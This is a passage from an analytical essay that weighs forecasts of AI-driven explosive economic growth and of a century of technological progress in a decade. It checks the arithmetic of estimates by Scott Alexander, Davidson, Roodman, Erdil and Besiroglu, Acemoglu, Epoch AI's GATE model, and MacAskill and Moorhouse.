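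A different objection is that the steps can make up for one another. A student with an even chance of passing each of five unrelated exam papers passes all five about 3% of the time, but may still have an even chance of reaching the pass mark on the total. Similarly, better algorithms would reduce the number of chips needed, and cleverer AI could make do with clumsier robots. The essay partly allows for this by considering a range of chip requirements, from about 100,000 silicon wafers, which would be easy to make, to a billion, which would be nearly impossible. But it still treats algorithms, cost, robots and production as separate steps. It also lists wars only as a source of delay, although a war could lead governments to spend more on AI.

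Long chains may also produce estimates that are too low because of how people choose the numbers. Suppose an event has an 80% chance and someone splits it into four equally likely steps. Each step should then get about 95%, but a person who thinks each sounds uncertain might write 85%, and the product would fall to 52%. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They respond that they chose generic steps, which any route to transformative AGI must include, and that listing steps draws attention to the many futures in which AI makes great progress but falls short.

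Breaking the probability into steps helps because people who guess the whole probability at once can easily forget a necessary step. But the essay is better evidence that its definition of transformative AGI is demanding than that the chance is 0.4%. Ten steps at 80% each would give 11%, and ten at 90% would give 35%, so modest errors all in the same direction could explain most of the gap between the essay's estimate and those of the contest's judges.

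### Combining a date with a delay

Forecasters can also express the arrival and speed-up chances as probability distributions over time. The blogger Scott Alexander did this for both in *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in 2026. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then estimates the gap between AGI and an AI that could advance technology by a century in a year if it had its own laboratories and factories. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under two years, 50% that it is under ten and 75% that it is under fifty.

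He expects a short gap because AI has gone from below a child's level to an expert's in many fields in a few years, and might continue past human level just as quickly, especially if it can improve itself. A long gap is possible because new technology usually comes from many people tinkering with the previous generation of it. If each generation takes more than a year to spread, no amount of intelligence will fit a hundred of them into one year. But Alexander points out that people now discover more in a year than they did in the century from 4100 BC to 4000 BC, so the pace can rise by orders of magnitude.

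The chance that this more powerful AI exists by 2045 depends on both the date and the gap. Alexander's figures divide each into four equally likely ranges. If the date and the gap are independent, each of the sixteen combinations has a one-in-sixteen chance. The table shows the share of cases in each combination where the gap ends by 2045, assuming all dates and gaps within a range are equally likely.

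| AGI arrives | Gap under 2 years | 2–10 years | 10–50 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2027 | 100% | 100% | 21% | 0% |
| 2027–2034 | 100% | 100% | 11% | 0% |
| 2034–2045 | 91% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| After 2045 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The sixteen cells average about 36%. Alexander gives AGI a 75% chance by 2045, but his figures imply about half that chance for AI that could deliver a century of technology in a year.

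Alexander's median date for AGI is 2034, and his median gap between AGI and the more powerful AI is ten years. On these assumptions, the chance of reaching the more powerful AI by 2044 is about 34%, not 50%. Even a very early AGI can't make up for a fifty-year gap, so the long tails push the combined median later than the sum of the two medians. If we spread the last quarter of his AGI dates evenly up to 2100, the combined chance reaches 50% only around 2060. His single most likely scenario is much earlier, with AGI in 2031 and the more powerful AI in the late 2030s. That scenario is consistent with the later median, because the most likely path can come well before the median when the delays might be very long.

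However, the date and the gap are probably correlated. Alexander cites self-improving AI as a reason to expect both an early AGI and a short gap. If the correlation were perfect, so that an earlier AGI always came with a shorter gap, adding the medians would be correct and the chance by 2044 would be 50%. His published figures therefore allow a chance of anywhere from about a third to a half by the mid-2040s, depending on the correlation, which he does not give.

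They also assume no catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, and no international pause. Alexander gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before AI becomes too powerful to stop. Multiplying 36% by the remaining 60% gives 21%. This may be too low, because he expects pauses mostly in worlds where AI develops slowly, and many of those would have missed the 2045 deadline anyway. A short pause might also end early enough to meet that deadline. Allowing for catastrophes would lower the figure.

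This is still only the probability that AI will have the ability, and people might not let it run the laboratories and factories. Alexander gives only a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them, mainly because of regulation. But a century of progress in a decade requires only a tenth of the pace he describes, and AI would presumably reach that sooner. He gives no probability for either adjustment, so neither the 36% nor the 21% is a direct estimate of a century of progress in a decade.

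### The same theory with different dates

Erdil and Matthew Barnett agree on much about how AI would speed up growth, but their timelines differ by decades. They worked together at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, and wrote its *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. According to *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, they expect AI to raise growth mainly by doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy, and less by automating research. Both later joined Mechanize, so they also have a commercial interest in this view. Fortune reported that the start-up predicts "explosive economic growth" from the complete automation of labor.

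In *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a conversation recorded in 2025, Erdil and Barnett gave median estimates of when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median was about 35 years away, and Barnett's was 10 to 15.

A lower speed-up chance pushes back the median date for explosive growth. Barnett thought AI capable of producing growth above 30% a year was 10 to 15 years away, or perhaps less, but he was only 70% to 80% sure that the growth would follow. His median for the growth itself was therefore 20 years or slightly more. With a speed-up chance of 75%, the overall chance reaches 50% only when the arrival chance reaches 67%, which takes longer than reaching 50%. A forecaster whose speed-up chance is below 50% has no median date, because the overall chance never reaches 50%. If asked when explosive growth will come, such a forecaster would give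 a misleading answer or none.

Much of the disagreement about dates is over which kind of progress to extrapolate. Erdil was impressed by how quickly AI had improved at mathematics and programming, but thought these skills would add little to the economy by themselves. He gave more weight to carrying out long plans, adapting to changing circumstances and doing simple tasks competently, where he saw slower improvement. These skills look easy because almost everyone has them, but evolution has had a very long time to refine them. This is a version of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are easy for people are often hard for computers. In chess, by contrast, computers needed roughly a 100,000-fold improvement in computing power and software combined to go from the level of a club player to that of a world champion. Such a wide gap between human players suggests that evolution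 never optimized people for chess.

Barnett accepted most of this. He had recently watched an AI agent repeatedly fail to find the button for the next web page. He suggested that the two of them might have started from different priors, the beliefs they held before looking at the evidence. Before studying AI, Erdil would have put 30% growth about 200 years away, while Barnett would have guessed late this century. Both had since moved their dates earlier, and revenue persuaded Erdil more than test scores did. In late 2023 he thought the leading AI companies might take ten years to reach annual revenue of $30 billion or $100 billion, but by 2025 he expected them to get there by 2028 or 2029.

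A month or so later, Erdil used revenue to estimate when AI would automate all remote work, meaning jobs that people can do from home. He valued that work at about $20 trillion a year worldwide. If the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its current exponential rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But young industries usually slow down as they grow. After inflation, the revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average during the 1990s and has doubled at most twice more since 2000. Erdil assumed some similar slowdown, and his median estimate was about 20 years. He also gave only about a 10% chance that, within the next decade, AI software progress would speed up tenfold for a few months without a large increase in computing power.

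The forecast also depends on the choice of milestone. In the conversation with Barnett, Erdil had estimated about 30 years until AI could do any job that could *in principle* be done remotely, a broader category than jobs people can already do from home. In the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo's median estimate for AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs was 4 years away, the researcher Ajeya Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

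Comparing medians can make forecasters seem to disagree more about a particular date than they do. Erdil gave a 30% chance that remote work would be fully automated within ten years. If he shared Barnett's speed-up chance of about 75%, multiplying the two would give roughly 22% by 2035. The same calculation for Barnett, using the early end of his range and a 50% chance of arrival by 2035, would give about 38%. On these assumptions, their probabilities for 2035 would differ by less than a factor of two, although their medians for 5% growth differed by a factor of two or three.

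## What do the history of growth and economic models suggest?

Past growth gives two very different starting points for judging whether technology could advance by a century in a decade. Income per person in the leading economies has grown steadily for about 150 years, at roughly 2% a year in the United States. Electricity, cars and computers arrived in that time without raising the rate, so extending this trend makes a tenfold speed-up look very unlikely. But growth in world output has accelerated over the past 10,000 years. In the estimates that Davidson uses, the growth rate first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BC, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. If that pattern continued, the growth rate would rise tenfold again.

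The first starting point can give a very low probability of explosive growth. In a survey of experts on long-run growth, every respondent thought it at least 90% likely that growth per person would average under 5% a year until 2100. Davidson notes that bell curves fit their answers well, and that such curves imply far less than a 1% chance of explosive growth. But the survey did not ask about outcomes less than 10% likely, so that figure comes from the shape of the curve rather than from the experts.

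The record of steady growth is also fairly short. Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives about 6% for the next decade after 15 decades without the event. The rule ignores how extreme the event is and would give the same 6% to growth of 300% a year, so this isn't a serious estimate for explosive growth. But a record this short can't by itself justify a probability as low as one in a thousand.

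Extending the longer, accelerating trend has already given a wrong forecast once. Growth took about 6,400 years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% and another 500 to reach 3%. If the time needed for the next tenfold rise had shrunk by the same proportion, growth would have reached 30% around 1940. Davidson puts more weight on the steady trend for near-term forecasts, because recent data are better, and more on the accelerating trend for forecasts many decades ahead.

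### Growth modes, a fitted curve and the burden of proof

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) divides history into eras, each with its own steady growth rate. In his preferred version of the model, revised in 2000, world output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and will double every 6.3 years once industry has fully taken over. Growth in each new era is more than a hundred times faster than in the one before. If the next jump is about as large as the earlier ones, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, and a century of ordinary economic growth will take six to ten weeks. Even a new era with a two-year doubling time, which Hanson regards as slow, would produce that much growth in eight and a half years.

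The main weakness is that Hanson had only two jumps to generalize from, or three if the spread of early humans counts as a jump from the slow growth of animal brains. The timing is especially uncertain. Two of the method's dates for the next jump, 1976 and 1996, had already passed when Hanson revised the paper, and the rest ranged from 2067 to 2120. The model also implies that world growth would exceed 5% a year by about 2020, but the actual rate was well below that. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson writes that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a much faster era within the next century.

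Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fits a single curve to world output since 10,000 BC. In its simplest form, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy:

growth rate = s × (output)^B

Here s is a constant. If B is zero, the economy grows at a constant rate, and if B is positive, a bigger economy grows faster. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46% and takes about two thirds as long as the one before. Because the doubling times shrink this way, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, and the curve reaches infinity. Roodman also added random shocks, such as epidemics, whose effects carry forward into later growth. The resulting median date for infinite output is 2047.

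Output can't become infinite. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a less technical account of the same work, Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and might grow enormously or collapse. A well-known reason for caution is that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. The population growth rate instead peaked in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

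Roodman's curve also overestimates recent growth. Without the random shocks, it implies that the world economy should now be growing by about 9% a year, roughly three times the usual rate. But it underestimated growth in the 19th century. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of what the model projected from earlier data, which suggests that the Industrial Revolution was a sudden break and not part of a smooth acceleration. Davidson's version of the model, which starts from the actual growth of recent decades, delays explosive growth by about 40 years, from the 2040s to the 2080s.

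The ancient data are poor too. The first figure in Roodman's series is an estimated 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 each. In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel questioned whether such data show a long acceleration at all. Discussing this critique, Roodman conceded that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes, all of which may be in the past. But he added that a series of ever larger jumps could still end in a growth explosion, as Hanson's model implies.

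In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, gave AI that could automate essentially all the work of advancing science and technology a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Karnofsky uses the same history to argue that this forecast does not need extraordinary proof, because the expectation of slower change is based only on the last couple of centuries, which may be a "blip" in a much longer acceleration. Karnofsky also cites an estimate, based on little more than how long and how hard people have been trying to build AGI, that gives an 8% chance of success by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

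This argument makes a radical forecast easier to accept but doesn't provide much evidence for it. The starting probability can also vary enormously with the choice of comparison. In the same essay, Karnofsky considers the chance that any given century is the most important in history, and different ways of counting centuries give answers from below 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 1,000. Karnofsky also says today's steady growth is a reason to doubt forecasts of transformative AI by 2036 or earlier. Davidson, Roodman and Karnofsky broadly agree, but they worked for the same organization and drew on one another's research, so their opinions are not independent.

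### Why growth models explode when machines replace labor

Many growth economists explain both trends with one mechanism. For most of history, a larger economy could feed more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas made the economy larger. From about 1880, families in richer countries had fewer children as their incomes rose. Extra output then made people richer instead of more numerous, which broke this feedback loop. Davidson thinks this explains the end of the acceleration better than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas does.

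Adding machines can't restore the loop while people still have to operate them. If a company keeps buying laptops for the same staff, the first few may help a great deal, but eventually nobody is free to use another one. Now suppose that AI and robots can do every job more cheaply than people. The loop then runs as follows:

1. Firms invest part of their output in AI workers and the machines they use.
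2. Twice as many workers with twice as many machines can produce twice as much, just as a second copy of every factory would.
3. Some of the AI workers do research. Every factory can use a new idea at once, so output more than doubles.
4. The larger output pays for a larger investment in the next round.

Roodman illustrates the acceleration with an imaginary economy that starts with one unit of every input, including technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation, investment doubles every input. Doubling the workers and machines doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so each input rises by 4, from 2 to 6, and output rises to 6 × 6, or 36. In the third generation, each input rises to 42 and output to 1,764. Output therefore grows 4-fold in the first generation, 9-fold in the second, and 49-fold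 in the third.

In this example, new ideas are too easy to find. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate for the US economy implying that doubling research resources eventually raises TFP by only about 25%. The loop still accelerates, because if twice as many workers and machines double output and better technology adds another 25%, total output rises 2.5-fold. The acceleration would disappear only if doubling the workers and machines raised output by less than about 60%, perhaps because land or energy had become scarce.

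Standard models don't predict explosive growth today because they leave out part of the feedback loop between output and inputs. In Robert Solow's influential model, labor and technology grow at fixed rates no matter how rich the economy becomes, so growth eventually settles at a steady rate. Roodman found that when a model lets people invest in every input, including labor and technology, output almost always explodes or decays instead of growing steadily.

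Supporters of explosive growth can fairly say that they have changed only one assumption in ordinary economics, but it is a very large change. Economists developed these models for economies that depend on human workers, and nobody has been able to test them on an economy that doesn't. The models also predict explosive growth only if machines replace labor very widely, in physical jobs as well as in offices and laboratories.

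### Davidson's estimate and Benjamin Jones's review

Davidson's published summary gives explosive growth this century a probability of *more than* 10%. An appendix gives a best guess of about 30%, built from these steps:

| Step | Davidson's probability |
|---|---|
| By 2080, AI can do any job that a top human worker could do remotely | 45% |
| Such AI tends to produce explosive growth | 80% |
| No unexpected bottleneck prevents it | 75% |
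| All three | 27% |

A small chance of explosive growth without such AI brings the total to about 28%, which Davidson rounds up. Davidson based the 45% mainly on a forecast of when enough computing power to match the brain would become affordable, and gave a weight of about 15% each to a survey of AI researchers and an estimate from the history of other ambitious research projects. The 80% reflects Davidson's strong preference for theories in which growth ultimately comes from ideas. These theories usually predict explosive growth once machines replace labor.

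In this appendix, explosive growth means more than ten years in which output *per person* grows by over 30% a year, starting before 2100. Ten such years would multiply income per person about twice as much as a century at 2% a year. Davidson's 30% probability is therefore one of the few published estimates of the chance of at least a century's worth of economic growth in a decade. Davidson says that on another day the estimate might have been as low as 15% or as high as 60%.

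Davidson considered a slowdown more likely than an explosion. The appendix gives a 40% chance that growth per person falls below 1.5% a year and a 25% chance that it stays roughly the same. Another 8% is for growth above 5% a year for more than two decades without an explosion, and the fastest of these cases would fit a century of growth into two decades. The 40% rests on the same theory as the case for an explosion. If ideas keep getting harder to find, the world needs ever more researchers to keep growing at the same pace, and a population that stops growing can't supply them. AI could provide them, but if it doesn't, the theory predicts slower growth.

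Some of these figures are out of date. The 45% dates from 2021, and the median answers from the 2026 expert panel imply a 60% chance of AGI by 2065. With Davidson's other two steps unchanged, that gives 36% before counting the chance that AGI arrives later. Davidson was more doubtful about the years before 2040, partly because of work by the economist William Nordhaus, who had checked US data up to 2014 for seven signs of approaching explosive growth. Five showed no movement toward it, and the other two moved so slowly that explosive growth would begin only around 2100.

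The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones of Jones and Tonetti) reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, he calls growth of 30% a year "very unlikely" and objects to how Davidson uses history. Going from 0.3% to 3% is a tenfold increase, but the ratio depends heavily on the ancient growth rate, which nobody knows well. If growth was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and by the same logic 300% a year should seem possible. Jones thinks it safer to conclude that growth has risen by about three percentage points. Another rise of that size would take world growth to about 6%, and a century of ordinary growth would then take around 50 years.

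Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same argument to dismiss 3% growth. This is a good answer to anyone who rules out 30% growth altogether, but it does not show that 30% is likely. The historical ratio is too uncertain to justify much more than keeping an open mind, and the case for explosive growth depends mostly on what AI would do to the economy.

Jones also points out that growth of 30% a year would be extreme, making people roughly 1,000 times richer in 25 years. Jones doubts that anyone could build the necessary infrastructure that quickly, or that owners of the old equipment and workers with the old skills would allow it. Davidson replied that large gains need not require unfamiliar technology. Some people already consume more than $1 million of goods and services a year, about 100 times average world output per person, and bringing everyone to that level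 in 18 years would mean growth of about 30% a year. But many of the things rich people buy, such as large homes in desirable places, are scarce, and AI workers could not easily supply them to everyone.

A century of progress in a decade would require a rise of 7 to 19 times, depending on the measure, so the 1,000-fold figure is less of a problem for it. Jones's deeper objection is that growth depends on whatever remains hard to improve. For example, self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them would not get anyone across town faster. Faster travel would require AI to invent a better way to travel and people to build it.

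### Nine objections to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu describe three ways that AI able to replace most human workers could raise growth above 30% a year. One is the loop in which AI workers produce both goods and ideas. Another requires only cheap AI workers and no new ideas. They estimate that the hardware needed to match a human worker costs about $15,000. At that price, investing a fifth of the economy's output would be enough. This estimate assumes that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the true figure is ten times higher, the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Cheaper hardware could solve that problem. Prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate they would fall tenfold in a little over eight years.

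The third possibility is a one-time jump in output. Suppose AI makes 90% of tasks almost free and people concentrate on the other 10%. Under fairly pessimistic assumptions about how much the tasks depend on one another, output rises 100-fold. If this takes ten years, growth averages 58% a year. Over 20 years it averages 26%, which is below the usual threshold for explosive growth but still adds up to far more than a century of economic growth. Over 50 years it averages less than 10%. But the calculation assumes an almost unlimited supply of AI labor, and Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

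They then assessed nine reasons why explosive growth might not happen even with such AI:

| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Unlikely | Restrictions would have to hold across the world for decades, despite huge incentives to break them |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | Unlikely | Energy use could rise about 1,000-fold and built-up land nearly 100-fold |
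| Automation spreads slowly | Unlikely | Automating the last few tasks removes the last bottlenecks, so growth would be very fast near the end |
| People can't make AI reliable enough to use | Unlikely | People would have to keep a large share of tasks, perhaps a quarter, for themselves |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Unlikely | Agencies would have the money and motive to improve their methods |
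| Research proves harder than expected | Very unlikely | More AI workers could raise output even without new ideas |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | Very unlikely | Output could still rise eightfold if a quarter of tasks stayed human |
| Earlier technologies did not accelerate growth | Very unlikely | None of them could replace labor in general |
| Physics limits growth | Very unlikely | The economy is still several orders of magnitude away from the known limits |

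The reply on regulation draws on the Industrial Revolution. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain tried to keep its new technology to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machines. Smugglers got both out anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the laws. But Britain meant those laws to stop other countries from catching up while it industrialized as fast as it could, so they are weaker evidence about a government that wants to slow AI at home, or about an agreement among the few countries able to build it.

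Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" if AGI arrives this century. This is consistent with their view that each of the nine objections is unlikely to succeed, because any one of them would be enough to prevent explosive growth. As an illustration, suppose that each "unlikely" objection has a 15% chance of blocking explosive growth and each "very unlikely" one has a 5% chance. If the objections are independent, the chance that all nine fail is only 36%. Erdil and Besiroglu expect them to be correlated, since very capable AI would help to overcome many obstacles at once, and this raises the chance that all nine fail.

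Karger and colleagues therefore had good reason to report the estimate as conditional. The even odds in the introduction also depend on whether widespread automation arrives, so both figures can be right only if AGI this century is nearly certain or if "about even" covers a wide range. Erdil and Besiroglu make their detailed case only for the conditional estimate. They also call any conditional probability below 20% "unreasonably low", at least for AI that can do most or all tasks in the economy. That is a judgment about how strong the arguments are, and economists such as Jones, who give more weight to bottlenecks, might disagree.

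An objection can rule out explosive growth and still make little difference to whether a century of technological progress could happen in a decade or two. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a slow case in which output rises 10,000-fold over 80 years. Growth would then be about 12% a year, far below their threshold for explosive growth, but every two decades would still bring about 78 years' worth of ordinary economic growth.

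### How other economists arrive at less than 2%

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, expects AI to add very little to growth over ten years. He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports that he puts the affected share at about 5% of output and the total productivity gain at 0.71% over the decade, which implies an average saving of about 14%. Output grows somewhat more than productivity because higher productivity encourages investment, but *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts his forecast for the gain in output at less than 2% over the ten years.

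Acemoglu's estimate of the affected share is small because he expects AI to help much less with hard tasks than with easy ones. Easy tasks, such as transcribing a recording, have a clear measure of success and a simple way to achieve it. Hard tasks, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class of teenagers, depend on context, and it may take a long time to find out whether someone did them well. Anton Korinek, an economist whose scenarios include growth of 18% a year, sees difficulty as a continuous scale and expects AI to keep becoming capable of harder tasks.

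Acemoglu's method would not produce explosive growth even if AI affected a larger share of tasks. If AI affected half the economy and halved the cost of every task there, productivity would rise by 25% over ten years, or about 2.3% a year. The method measures a one-time saving. It leaves out AI researchers who speed up the discovery of new ideas, and the feedback loop in which extra output pays for more AI workers. Those omissions are reasonable for a tool that helps with a few tasks over ten years, but they make the result a poor guide to what would happen if AI could do nearly everything.

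Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous (GATE) model centers on a feedback loop that Acemoglu leaves out. In the model, investment funds more chips, better chips and better algorithms, which allow AI to automate more tasks, and the extra output funds further investment. Potlogea and Ho report that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it has automated 50% to 70%.

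| Assumption or result | Acemoglu | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected | About 5% of output within ten years | A share that can rise to 100% |
| Effect on those tasks | A one-time cost saving | A supply of AI labor that keeps growing |
| Does extra output pay for more AI? | No | Yes |
| Growth | Under 2% in total over ten years | Over 30% a year at 50–70% automation |

The share of tasks that AI affects explains only part of the disagreement. If AI affected 30% of the economy and saved 14% on each task, Acemoglu's method would give a productivity gain of about 4% over ten years. At the same level of automation, GATE gives more than 20% every year. Most of the difference comes from how much AI labor the economy gets once it can automate a task, and how quickly that supply grows.

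Potlogea and Ho tried to slow growth in the model by assuming that AI developers capture only part of the value they create, that investors doubt whether full automation is possible, and that workers who lose a task to AI can't move to another. With all three changes, growth was still 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation. They had expected bottlenecks to matter more. But the model doesn't separately account for robotics or the time businesses take to adopt new technology, so these results don't show how either would affect growth.

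GATE's short-term forecasts are also implausible. Its standard settings give world growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The model's optimal investment in AI for 2025 alone is $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of world output, while OpenAI's Stargate, one of the largest AI projects, had commitments of $500 billion. Potlogea and Ho see this gap partly as evidence that the world is investing too little in AI, but it could equally mean that investors know about obstacles the model omits. Potlogea and Ho say that GATE is meant for qualitative lessons rather than precise forecasts, and they reject near-certainty on either side.

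Published forecasts have not converged since. AI Frontiers found in May 2026 that they ranged from 0.1 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, expected barely 0.5 points, and the bank Goldman Sachs expected 1.5. Acemoglu's 0.71% is a total for ten years, or about 0.07% a year, while Korinek's 18% is a yearly rate. The gap between them is therefore about 250-fold, rather than the 25-fold that AI Frontiers gives. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues were much nearer to Acemoglu, with a median forecast of 3.5% growth a year even after rapid AI progress.

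GATE's results are also more about output than technology. The model includes better chips and AI algorithms but no growth in TFP, so its explosive growth comes from adding huge numbers of AI workers to an economy whose methods otherwise stay the same. It could therefore produce a century of economic growth in a decade without a century of technological progress. Potlogea and Ho reasonably expect that including TFP growth would make the results more dramatic.

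## Why do proponents think AI researchers would bring a tenfold speed-up?

GATE and most of the other growth models forecast output, but in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast technology itself, using an equation that economists use to relate research to productivity growth. They argue that the supply of skilled researchers has always limited how fast technology advances. The human supply grows slowly, but the amount of research that AI can do is growing extremely fast. Once AI does as much research as people do, the total will grow almost as fast as AI's contribution. They calculate that this would be far more than enough for a century of progress in a decade, even though each extra researcher adds less than the one before.

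### How fast research effort is growing

The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year, doubling roughly every 18 years. To estimate the equivalent growth for AI, MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply two trends. The first is the falling cost of running AI at a given level of ability. When GPT-3.5 came out in late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 for it to process a million tokens, the small pieces of text that language models work with. By early 2025, a model with better test scores cost about $0.04, a 500-fold drop in under three years, or about tenfold a year. The second is the computing power available for running AI, which was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If companies used both gains only to run more copies of equally capable AI, the number of copies could grow 25-fold each year.

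MacAskill and Moorhouse think 25-fold is an underestimate. Companies could use some of the gains to make AI smarter instead of running more copies, and in some fields an exceptional human researcher is hundreds of times more productive than a typical one. The 25-fold figure also leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools. Anthropic informally estimated that these added another threefold gain a year, which would bring the total to 75-fold.

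Proponents describe AI research effort as growing 600 times faster than human effort, because a 25-fold rise in a year is growth of 2,400%, while human effort grows by 4%. This ratio is misleading because it depends on measuring growth by the year. Measured by the month, the same trends are 31% and 0.33%, and the ratio is about 94. Doubling times give a fairer comparison. At this rate, AI effort doubles about every 11 weeks, roughly 80 times as fast as human effort. That difference is still very large, and the main calculation doesn't use the 600-fold figure.

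At this growth rate, AI would soon overtake human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI starting with the equivalent of 100,000 expert researchers, compared with about ten million human ones. Growing 25-fold a year, it would catch up in 17 months, and two years after that it would match more than six billion human researchers.

### From research effort to technology

The equation that turns research effort into technological progress is:

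growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the level of technology, measured by TFP.
- S is total research effort, human and AI.
- α (alpha) is a constant that sets the overall productivity of research.
- λ (lambda) describes how much researchers get in one another's way. At 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At 0.75, the value MacAskill and Moorhouse use, they make it only 1.7 times as fast, because some of them duplicate one another's work.
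- β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. At their value of 2.4, each doubling of the technology level makes the same group of researchers about five times slower at improving it further.

Together, λ and β express the diminishing returns to research. Both values come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared research effort with productivity growth. They estimated that research effort grew by an average of 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015, while technology advanced at a roughly constant pace. The economy therefore needed twice as much research about every 16 years to maintain that pace.

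Historical data can't easily show how much of this decline in productivity comes from ideas getting harder to find and how much from crowding among researchers. If crowding has no effect (λ = 1), the difficulty of finding ideas must explain the whole decline, and Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.1. If λ is 0.75, crowding explains part of the decline, and their estimate of β falls to 2.4. The value of 0.75 is an assumption, though MacAskill and Moorhouse cite some evidence that λ is above 0.5.

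The baseline of 1.25% a year follows from these values. Research effort growing at 4% a year raises the pace of progress by 0.75 × 4%, or 3% a year. Each 1% advance in technology lowers the pace by 2.4%, because ideas get harder to find. The two effects cancel when technology grows by 3% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. If technology advanced faster than that, the second effect would outweigh the first, and progress would slow to 1.25% a year again.

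The equation therefore predicts that progress will stay faster only if research effort keeps growing faster. A single jump in the number of researchers, however large, produces a burst of progress that fades.

### How much research a century in a decade needs

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate the required effort in two steps:

1. To make technology advance ten times faster immediately, S^0.75 must rise tenfold. S itself must therefore rise by 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5-fold.
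2. With technology advancing ten times faster, ideas also get harder to find ten times faster. To keep up the pace, research effort must grow ten times as fast as usual, at 40% a year instead of 4%. Over ten years this multiplies it about 29-fold.

Multiplying 21.5 by 29 gives a total increase of about 620-fold.

The 620-fold estimate is slightly too low because of how growth compounds. A century of 4% growth multiplies research effort about 50-fold, not 29-fold, so compressing that century into exactly ten years requires an increase of 21.5 × 50, or nearly 1,100-fold. A 620-fold increase would deliver only about 90 years of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse also solved the equation numerically for effort that grows steadily rather than jumping suddenly, and found that it must roughly double every year. This amounts to about a 1,000-fold increase over the decade, the figure they use in the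 rest of their argument.

In the exact calculation, the 50-fold increase is the extra research that a century of progress would require at any speed. The further 21.5-fold increase is needed to finish in ten years, because so many researchers working at once duplicate one another's work. Spreading the progress over two decades lowers this second factor to about 8.5 and the total increase to about 430-fold. It also gives research effort twice as long to grow. Starting from human-AI parity, when AI has already doubled total research effort, effort would need to grow about 34% a year to finish in two decades, compared with about 100% a year to finish in one.

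The result does not depend much on the value of λ. If λ were 1, going faster would multiply the requirement by only ten, and the ten-year version would need about a 500-fold increase. If λ were 0.5, it would need about a 5,000-fold increase. The true value for AI may be closer to 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that about half of the apparent crowding among human researchers is a decline in their average ability, because the most talented people go into research first. Copies of an AI system would not get less able as their number grew.

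### Two cases for the decade after parity

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a conservative and an aggressive case for what happens once AI reaches parity. In the conservative case, a shortage of electrical power has already stopped training runs from growing, and there is no software feedback loop. Better algorithms still make AI 2.5 times as efficient each year, and the computing power for running it doubles each year. Together these multiply AI research effort by 5 each year, or by about ten million over the decade.

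In the aggressive case, parity comes early enough to leave plenty of room for larger training runs, and AI also speeds up the improvement of its own software. Each year, training compute doubles, algorithms become 5 times as efficient, and computing power for running AI grows 2.5-fold. Together, these gains increase AI research effort 25-fold a year, or about 100 trillion-fold over the decade.

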